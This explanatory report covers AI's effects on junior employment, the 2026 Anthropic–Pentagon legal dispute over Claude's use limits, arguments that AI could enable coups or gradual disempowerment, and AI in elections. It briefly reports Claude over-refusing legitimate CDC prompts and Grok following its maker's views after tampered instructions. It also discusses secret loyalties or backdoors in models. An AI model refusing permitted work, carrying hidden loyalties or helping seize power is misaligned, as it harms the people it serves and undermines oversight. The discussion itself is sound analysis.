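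The fifth fact is the most direct evidence that AI is involved. It draws on the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies what people ask Claude to do and whether Claude does the task for them (automation) or helps them do it. Occupations with one standard deviation more automation had about 10 percentage points less growth in employment of 22-to-25-year-olds. The relationship weakened with age and almost vanished among workers over 40. Occupations where Claude more often helped people do their tasks had slightly faster employment growth, about 2 points, among workers aged 41 to 49. Claude's users may not be typical, but a general hiring slump would not obviously produce this pattern.

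Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is best at codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Beginners have plenty of this knowledge, but experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, which comes from practice, so AI may make experienced workers more useful instead of replacing them. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. But the link between codified knowledge and slow employment growth for beginners was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for education.

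### How far the 19% figure can be trusted

The researchers say their study describes what happened and does not estimate what AI caused. In a summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they write that neither their paper nor any other single study is definitive evidence. They give three main reasons for caution.

First, exposed and less exposed jobs were already diverging before ChatGPT. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, early in the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points on the same measure, and the earlier gain was already gone by November 2022. Whatever caused the fall before ChatGPT may also have caused some of the fall after it.

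Education also affects the estimate. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, whereas no occupation in the least exposed group has a workforce with more than 35% graduates. When the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates, the relative decline for young workers in the most exposed group shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. Something else that hurt graduates, such as disrupted education during the pandemic, may explain half of the decline. But AI may be best at what people learn at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. It is safer to treat 9 and 18 as the ends of a range than to choose one.

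The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a much smaller gap than ADP's records. In the survey, employment of young workers from 2022 to 2024 grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, and the confidence interval included zero. The gap in ADP's records over the same period was 13.2 points. The two sources agree closely about professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree mostly about education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows employment of young workers growing faster in exposed jobs than in other jobs. The Census Bureau also changed how it weights the survey, which explains some of the difference.

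ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so the 19% figure is better evidence about offices than about the whole economy. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports a similar reading, using data through September 2026 from the Current Population Survey, the monthly government survey behind the official unemployment rate. The number of young workers in exposed jobs fell by about an eighth relative to the number in other jobs, after subtracting the same comparison for older workers, but it hardly changed in absolute terms.

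### Are more graduates unemployed?

If firms have stopped hiring beginners, more graduates should be unemployed. Fairlie and Wu checked this using the Current Population Survey. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education, focusing on June, July and August, when new graduates look for work. This group's unemployment rate is normally almost two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with the four previous summers. They also compared young graduates with older graduates and with young people without a degree.

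Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly by any of these comparisons. Fairlie and Wu also counted "sidelined" graduates, who want a job but are left out of the official rate because they have not searched for one in the past four weeks. Including them makes the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026, though it can't rule out a smaller or slower effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the same survey is very noisy for small groups of workers. The baseline also includes the summers of 2024 and 2025, when AI may already have reduced hiring, so the comparison would understate a gradual effect.

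At the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Kaymak (2026) studied occupations and reached a different result. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* found that since late 2022 unemployment had risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among young workers. People in these occupations were not losing their jobs any faster, but those out of work took longer to find new ones.

Both results can be true because they concern different people. Official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked is not counted in any occupation. Kaymak's comparison is therefore more informative about young people who have already had a job, while Fairlie and Wu's includes those looking for their first. Fairlie and Wu also looked for a change in one summer, whereas Kaymak measured a rise over almost four years.

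AI exposure explains only part of the increase in the time people take to find work. In *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), Borovičková and Macaluso, economists at the Richmond Fed, calculate that less exposed workers account for about half of the fall in the job-finding rate since mid-2023. They call AI exposure an important cause but not the dominant one. Business Journal Daily also describes earlier research by Kaymak, which found that graduates' advantage in finding work began to change around 2000, long before language models.

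### The missing office jobs

Another way to look for hiring that never happened is to estimate how many jobs there would be if past growth had continued. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, did this in a November 2026 report with RAISE US, a group whose founders include a former US commerce secretary. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–19 rate. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

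The size of the shortfall depends on the choice of trend. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, used growth from 2015 to 2019 and got a figure twice as large. The trend from 2005 to 2019 is slower because it includes the financial crisis and a deep recession, while 2015 to 2019 were all years of growth. The two counts also appear to cover slightly different jobs. Neither trend shows how many people employers would have hired without AI, since growth can slow for many reasons. The missing jobs are also not all junior ones.

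The Burning Glass Institute's figures for job advertisements are more specific to beginners. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while the share across the broader economy had hardly changed. This fits the Stanford findings, though the drop is modest.

### How hiring can fall without unemployment rising in step

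Unemployment may be a poor measure of lost junior jobs. Suppose, for example, that firms employ 1,000 young people in jobs exposed to AI, and 300 of them leave each year. The firms used to hire 300 replacements but now hire 250, so after a year they employ 950 without laying anyone off. Of the 50 people the firms would once have hired, 20 take other work, 15 stay in education or stop looking, and 15 keep searching. Junior employment in these jobs has fallen by 5%, but only 15 more people count as unemployed.

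Young people who take work outside their field may still be worse off, such as a graduate who trained in accounting and ends up waiting tables, but the unemployment rate counts them as employed.

The Dallas Fed found evidence that the decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations came mainly from fewer people moving straight into a job from outside the workforce, as students do when they graduate. Layoffs and slower job-finding among the unemployed contributed little. Kaymak's later analysis also found that layoffs were not the cause, but it differs from the Dallas Fed's in finding longer job searches.

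Young workers are also a small part of the labour force (people aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample), so even a large change in their employment hardly affects the total. About 159 million Americans have jobs, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026). If each of the 1.5 million missing jobs in the Burning Glass Institute's larger group had left one person unemployed, the national unemployment rate would be about 0.9 percentage points higher. That is an upper limit, and the true effect is probably much smaller, since many of those people will have found other work.

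### Lost training for beginners

Junior jobs also prepare people for senior ones. Greathouse (2026) argues in *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice* that employers who automate junior tasks without replacing the learning they provide may save time now but have fewer managers later. Trainee radiologists face the same problem if AI takes over the easy scans. The problem would be worse if Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right that tacit knowledge protects experienced workers from AI, because people mostly learn it at work.

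Employers may fail to prevent this even if they see it coming. A firm that pays to train a beginner can later lose the worker, and those skills, to a competitor. Each firm can therefore save money by hiring experienced people whom other firms have trained, but this stops working if every firm does it.

Employers seem to be shifting towards experienced workers. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports, using figures from the job site Indeed, that American advertisements for entry-level jobs fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while those for senior jobs rose by 14.7%. Beginners also face more competition for the remaining entry-level jobs, as people with at least ten years' experience sent 30% of the applications. Jobs still labelled entry-level may have stricter requirements. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds*, reports that they have changed into jobs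 that young workers cannot get.

None of this proves that a shortage of experienced workers will follow. Fairlie and Wu point out that AI could also reduce the expertise people need to enter an occupation. A beginner with a good AI tutor might learn faster than one who spends two years on routine tasks. If models can eventually do senior work too, companies may never need the people they failed to train, but those people will still have lost their careers. A shortage would also take years to appear, since a graduate whom nobody hired in 2024 might not have reached a senior post until the 2030s.

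### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to borrow and expand, so they may hire fewer people. In a 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet show that vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and then fell sharply. They argue that employment fell later, after November, because firms had already stopped hiring and their staff numbers shrank as people left.

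ChatGPT cannot have caused a decline that began before its release, so Iscenko and Curto Millet are right about 2022. The Stanford researchers partly agree. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), they report that the decline for young exposed workers becomes significant only in 2024 once they control for changes in each firm's total employment. They attribute at least part of the earlier decline to causes other than AI.

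Interest rates are a poor explanation for what happened after that. The occupations most sensitive to rates include construction, which has little exposure to AI, and adjusting for this sensitivity only reduces the decline in the Stanford study from 17.9 points to 17.8. The gap also kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. The adjustment is imperfect because the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and does not treat young workers separately, but it would have to be badly wrong for interest rates to explain most of the gap.

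Over-hiring during the pandemic is a better explanation for some companies. Technology firms in particular hired heavily in 2021 and may have had too many staff. But if over-hiring were the main cause, employment in exposed occupations should have stopped falling once it returned to its earlier level relative to other jobs. It had reached that level by November 2022, and for young workers it has since fallen about 17 points further. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference to the Stanford results.

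Levanon makes a similar argument about office jobs in general. Less than a tenth of his 3 million missing jobs are in the information sector, the one closest to technology, and most of the rest are in professional and business services. He thinks the sectors he studied had not over-hired, because their total employment had only just returned to its trend by late 2022. But the same employment could look too high against a trend with slower growth, and the Burning Glass report itself lists the end of the pandemic hiring boom as a possible cause of the shortfall.

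Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation. New employees learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues, so firms whose staff work from home may prefer people who need less help. The Harvard economist David Deming told NPR that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release and that he thinks "it's more like remote work". Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment among young graduates in 2026 was related to whether people could do an occupation's work remotely, although overall unemployment had not risen.

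The jobs people can do from home are often the ones AI can do, so it is hard to separate the effects of remote work and AI on the hiring of young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, and found that young workers still did worse in the ones more exposed to AI. Remote work therefore cannot be the whole explanation. But Lambert and Schindler, using online career profiles and job advertisements, found that the link between AI and junior hiring was much weaker once they accounted for remote work. The two causes may also reinforce each other, because firms that had adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt AI.

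Low hiring in general has also hurt young people. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) points to a slowdown in summer hiring of teenagers, even in sectors that AI barely affects. When firms hire and dismiss few people, the harm falls mainly on newcomers. This could widen the Stanford gap even if AI had no effect, because many people enter exposed occupations only after college and so depend more on new hiring at ages 22 to 25. But the gap also appears in jobs that do not require a degree, where this later entry should matter less.

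The evidence best fits several causes acting at different times. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom probably started the decline, and AI has probably contributed to it since 2024, mainly in office work. It is still unknown how much of the later decline is due to AI and how much to remote work.

### Data that could separate the causes

Each explanation predicts something different about which firms cut junior hiring and when they resume it:

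| Main cause | What one would expect to see | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Junior hiring falls after a firm adopts AI, mostly in the jobs it automates | Payroll records linked to each firm's use of AI |
| Interest rates or a weak economy | The gap narrows as borrowing gets cheaper and hiring recovers | Monthly employment by age and occupation during a recovery |
| Pandemic over-hiring | The firms that grew most in 2021 cut most, then start hiring again | Each firm's hiring since before 2020 |
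| Remote work | Junior hiring recovers at firms that bring staff back to the office | Records of where each firm's staff work |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not link their payroll records to firms' use of AI, because ADP removes the firms' identities. They compared states instead, and found that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs had fallen furthest, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. We would expect this if AI were responsible, but those states may also differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies or more remote work.

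Even records of each firm's AI use would not show whether AI reduced junior hiring. A firm that needs to save money might adopt AI and stop hiring without either causing the other. Researchers would learn more from a large company that introduced AI to its offices in random order and recorded junior hiring in each. They would also need to know when managers decided to cut hiring and when AI took over the work. If managers cut hiring because of what they expect AI to do, it could recover where AI falls short of their expectations.

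Better national data would help show whether the payroll findings apply outside ADP's customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the ideal as frequent employment records for everyone, with ages and occupations. The Current Population Survey records occupations but includes too few young people in each. ADP's data cover enough young people, but the firms that use ADP aren't a representative sample.

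In September 2026, Berger (2026) reported in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* growing evidence that the American labour market's recovery had regained momentum. This recovery may soon help show whether a weak economy was the main cause of the weaker hiring of young people in exposed occupations. If it was, their hiring should recover along with other hiring. If the gap between the two keeps widening while other hiring improves, AI and remote work become more likely explanations.

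## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over control of AI

When AI takes over people's work, it can affect who holds power as well as who gets paid. People sometimes refuse orders from an employer or a government, and if AI does the work instead, somebody has to decide what it will refuse to do. In 2026 Anthropic and the American government went to court over one such decision, Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

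### The two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out those two uses, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and could not enforce them technically. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

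That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain and cut it off. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

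Amodei refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

He gave different reasons for the two restrictions. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved, mainly because he thought today's models were not reliable enough to run them. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to help the Pentagon improve them. A more reliable model would answer most of this objection, though he also wanted safeguards that do not exist yet.

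The objection to surveillance is a worry about AI's effects on society. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and a better model would do this more thoroughly.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the same day that the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. If so, the restrictions would have changed little for the Pentagon in practice, and the dispute was mostly about who could impose them. But Parnell and Amodei may have meant different things by surveillance, since buying those records is legal.

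### Two laws and two rulings

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk. No American company had received this label before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

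Hegseth used two laws, which the legal publication Lawfare distinguishes by how many government contracts they can affect. Anthropic challenged them in separate courts:

| | Section 3252 | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Manipulate a product so that it fails, among other things |
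| Contracts it can affect | The Pentagon's | Potentially all federal contracts |
| Court | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The government's justification was a four-page memo that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had written after Trump and Hegseth announced their bans. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, nobody disputed that Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden.

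Its remaining reason was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin found that the bans were unlawful punishment for speech. She also doubted that officials really saw Anthropic as a saboteur, because Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war. In September the court upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*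 (2026). Anthropic had said it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The majority replied that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version indefinitely.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deception and sabotage, not a supplier that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind.

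The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, since the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. But the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found the government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism, while the appeals court found the government had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. There is evidence for both findings. Hegseth's deadline was about the contract, but Michael's memo listed Anthropic's dealings with the press among the reasons for the designation.

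As a result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the September ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports.

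As of 20 November, the court had not announced a decision on the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

### Who should limit the government's use of AI?

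The government's supporters argue that elected leaders, not companies, should decide how a country fights. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but says it cannot expect to become part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Another supplier might also impose limits that Anthropic's supporters would dislike, such as refusing to help defend an ally.

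There is also a practical argument that an army relying on AI needs to know it will work in an emergency. Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. According to Michael, Anthropic said in one meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission to make an exception. An officer under attack might not have time to make that call.

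The main argument on Anthropic's side is that "lawful" is a weak limit when the laws were written before the technology existed. If Congress has not yet restricted a new kind of surveillance, a government that promises only to obey the law can still use it. Anthropic also rejects the claim that its terms amount to a veto over operations. The terms restricted two kinds of use that both sides knew about in advance, and Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. A government that can punish suppliers for such terms can get powerful tools without accepting any limits beyond those already in law.

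Both sides agree that the Pentagon may buy AI from another company. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said the Pentagon could simply have done so, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But changing suppliers would not have fully removed Claude from military products, because contractors also build it into products they sell to the military. That gave the Pentagon a reason to exclude Claude from its own supply chain, but it does not justify banning Claude from civilian agencies or stopping contractors from using it for unrelated work.

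Anthropic's refusal may have affected which model the Pentagon used more than what the Pentagon could do with it. Hegseth told the company that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. One company's refusal limits a government only if its competitors also refuse. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) nonetheless lists employees of OpenAI and Google among those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

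### What people read and who gets the best models

People who worry that AI will concentrate power make three arguments. One is that the owner of a popular chatbot can influence what millions of people read. In July 2025, for example, Grok searched for Elon Musk's opinions. Musk's company, xAI, said the model had reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and had looked for its maker's views.

Two months earlier, Grok had started raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. xAI said somebody had changed Grok's instructions without permission. So a few lines of text can change what a chatbot tells all its users.

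Neither incident is evidence that Grok changed anyone's mind. Users noticed both quickly, because the first left visible searches and the second was strange. A slight bias would be harder to detect, because people usually see only the answers to their own questions, whereas anyone can compare a newspaper with its rivals. The danger of an unnoticed bias grows if models improve and people check them less.

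The second argument is that a company or a state can decide who gets the strongest models. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would deploy its new model Mythos for cybersecurity defense, and it gave access to selected government partners. Limiting access is reasonable because a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. But it also lets a company decide who can protect themselves first. Amodei says Anthropic has given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

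A government can use the same power. Trump's order led agencies with no military role, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, to suspend their use of Claude. Hegseth could have tried to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply a model on his terms. A government could go further and keep the best models for itself.

### Rulers who need fewer people

The third argument is that AI could replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose refusal to cooperate has limited what rulers can do. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies this argument to sudden seizures of power. A coup has always needed many people to take part or at least not to resist. If AI could run weapons, surveillance and government offices, a small group might need the cooperation of very few others.

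Suppose an illegal order needs the help of 500 people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing and alerting others. The chance that all 500 obey is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. If AI does most of the work and the order needs only 20 people, that chance rises to about 82%. Real people influence one another, so the true figures would be different, but a ruler who needs fewer helpers gives fewer people the chance to refuse.

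Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways for a small group to gain this advantage. AI systems could be openly loyal to a leader, they could have secret loyalties built into them, or the group could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Both sides of the Pentagon dispute feared something similar. Michael warned of "hidden biases or backdoors" in a supplier's model, which resembles a secret loyalty. Anthropic's supporters feared a state whose AI does whatever its leaders ask.

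*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose power slowly, without anyone planning a coup. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Each time AI does a job better or more cheaply, institutions have a reason to use it, and those that don't fall behind their competitors. Eventually institutions might not need people much, and people would have little to bargain with. Elections could continue but have less effect on what governments do.

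These arguments depend on several premises, and only some of them describe things that have already happened:

| Premise | Observed or forecast |
|---|---|
| Rulers have depended on the cooperation of many people | Observed |
| Refusals by those people have sometimes stopped rulers | Observed, but often they have not |
| AI will be able to do most of this work | Partly observed for office work, a forecast for soldiers |
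| AI will obey orders that people would have refused | Forecast |
| A small group will control this AI before others can respond | Forecast, needed only for a coup |
| Institutions will serve people less once they need them less | Forecast |

History supports the first two premises, though unevenly. Soviet special forces did not carry out a plan to storm the Russian parliament building in August 1991, and the coup collapsed within three days. But enough soldiers obeyed orders in Beijing in 1989 to clear the streets around Tiananmen Square by force. Replacing soldiers with AI therefore removes a check that sometimes works.

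The evidence on the third premise is changing quickly. Amodei wrote in February that the military was already using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He also said that models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei, whose company makes Claude, knows the technology well, but his judgement about reliability is almost a year old and will matter less as models improve.

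Whether AI would obey depends on how developers train it. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. But whoever controls a model can retrain it to remove a refusal from every copy, whereas a ruler has to win over soldiers who each decide for themselves.

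The closest evidence for the last premise comes from countries that depend on oil revenue. Their governments rely less on taxing citizens, and many are undemocratic, but political scientists disagree about how much of this oil explains. Norway is an oil-rich democracy, but it had strong institutions before it found oil. If institutions matter this much, the outcome may depend on what countries do before AI has replaced many people.

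### The executives' dispute in November 2026

In November the heads of several AI companies argued in public about how much AI should decide. The argument began with an Axios report, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Axios reported that some people at Anthropic thought sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions from humans. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against losing "agency and control".

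Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. The Straits Times noted that Amodei did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject.

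Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern, which he opposes, and letting it do particular tasks. His examples of tasks in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He thought giving AI more freedom in such cases would often be desirable and save many lives. He also said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses, to protect jobs or limit AI's ability to develop more powerful AI by itself.

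The distinction works well for a car but less well for a government office. Suppose AI gathers the facts about a benefits claim, drafts the decision and answers the appeal, while an official signs each letter. The official still has the authority to decide, but may no longer have the time or knowledge to disagree. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of change, where delegating each task is sensible but nobody decides to let AI govern.

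Keeping humans in control would not prevent power from concentrating either, because a president who seized power with the help of obedient AI would be a human in control. The executives all sell AI, which gives them a commercial reason to reassure the public, and Anthropic had gone public only the week before. None of their positions in this dispute settles which people should be in charge or who could overrule them.

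### Competition, open-weight models and law

Competition between AI companies does a good job of addressing some of these worries. People who distrust Grok can use another chatbot, and a customer that loses access to one company's models can often switch to another's. This protection is limited because few companies can afford to build leading models, and those companies may all give in to the same government. Competition can also weaken safeguards, because a company that imposes restrictions may lose a contract to one that doesn't.

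Open-weight models go further, because no company can withdraw or alter a copy that someone has already downloaded. They also help keep the market competitive, as the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo pointed out. An open-weight model would have removed part of the Pentagon's worry, since the Pentagon could keep and modify it without any supplier's help. But the Pentagon would still have to trust whoever trained the model, and the best open-weight models are Chinese.

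These models are some months behind the leading ones, which matters little for most uses but could matter in a contest for power. METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled about every four months. At that rate, a group with a six-month lead could use AI for tasks nearly three times as long as its opponents could. The gap would be wider if a company or government kept its best model secret. Opponents would also need enough computer chips to run their own models on a large scale.

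Open-weight models also make misuse harder to stop. A company can watch for criminals who use its model over the internet and close their accounts, but not when the model runs on somebody else's computer. Users, including governments, can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. A state that wants to search its citizens' messages does not need the best model, and it could download one that no supplier can restrict. Open weights therefore weaken AI companies' power over everyone else, but they also leave a company unable to refuse a government the use of its model.

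Laws can set limits that apply to every supplier. If Congress banned the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, or required agencies to get a warrant before buying personal records, the Pentagon could not avoid the rule by switching suppliers. Thayer's objection to private vetoes would not apply, because elected representatives would have set the limit. Congress has not settled the matter, though Amodei noted that members of both parties oppose buying such records without a warrant.

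Courts have provided some protection. A California judge had blocked the wider ban on Anthropic's technology by early April, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But courts give governments more freedom in matters of national security, where the most powerful uses of AI are likely to be. Voters can also remove a government that misuses AI. Both checks depend on officials to carry out court orders and count votes honestly, and on soldiers to accept the result, so these checks may weaken if AI replaces those people.

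Davidson and his colleagues propose building some of the old check into the AI. Developers would train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, including the developers themselves and heads of government. Independent experts would test the models for secret loyalties, and several institutions would have access to the best ones. This is compatible in principle with "all lawful uses", since a coup is not lawful, but a model might misjudge a lawful order and refuse it in the middle of a battle, which is the failure Katsas described. Militaries will probably accept such a safeguard only if tests show that these mistakes are very rare.

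## Elections and AI persuasion, 2024 to 2026

AI can also affect who holds power by changing what voters believe. Before the 2024 elections, people worried mainly about deepfakes, which are realistic but false recordings and pictures made with AI. Afterwards, reviewers knew of no election that deepfakes had decided. By the US midterms in November 2026, more of the worry was about chatbots, which sometimes give voters wrong information and are very good at changing people's minds.

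### The forecasts for 2024

*The apocalypse that wasn't* (Schneier and Sanders, 2024) describes 2024 as the biggest election year in history, with 3.7 billion people in 72 countries eligible to vote. That January, the World Economic Forum called misinformation the most severe short-term global risk and warned that AI was making it worse. The same month, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. CNAS's *AI's impact on elections is being overblown* (2024) quotes early predictions of a "tech-enabled Armageddon".

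The forecasters reasoned mostly that AI would make political persuasion and deception easier. Political operatives have edited photographs for decades, but Jackson and Conroy (2024), in *Apocalypse later?*, point out that AI lets a novice make a convincing forgery in moments. If fakes became that easy to make, there would be many more of them, and they would deceive more voters. Campaigns could also use AI to write a different message for each voter.

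When Meta released its open-weight model LLaMA in 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that it would not cause a surge of misinformation, as they recall in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*.

### Why the fakes had little effect

The sceptics were closer to the truth. According to *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* (2024), Schneier and Sanders concluded that deepfakes had not caused the "death of truth" people feared. Schneier said fakes did not seem to have decided any election they knew of.

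One reason is that false content was already easy to make, for example by putting a misleading caption on an old photograph. Narayanan and Kapoor found that half of the 78 known uses of AI they examined in the year's elections were not meant to deceive. For the deceptive ones, they estimated that making similar content without AI would have cost little. Who Targets Me's *Why didn’t AI ‘happen’ in 2024’s elections?* likewise argues that campaigns could already do most of what AI offered them.

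A fake also has no effect until people see it, and making one with AI does not get it an audience. Narayanan and Kapoor argued before 2024 that spreading misinformation is harder than producing it. The people most willing to read and share a political falsehood usually support the side it favours, so it confirms their opinion without changing their vote.

Even people who see a message from the other side seldom change their vote. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate was that canvassing, mail and advertising had no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections.

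Another reason, according to Who Targets Me, was that AI tools were not yet good or reliable enough for campaigns to use. Better models could remove that performance limit. The other reasons don't depend on how good the fakes are, so improvements in AI should weaken them less.

### What the reviews could not measure

No one can rerun an election without AI, so the reviews mostly had to rely on cases that somebody had noticed. They could easily miss a convincing fake shared in private messages. It is also easier to say that no deepfake is known to have decided an election than to estimate how many votes deepfakes changed.

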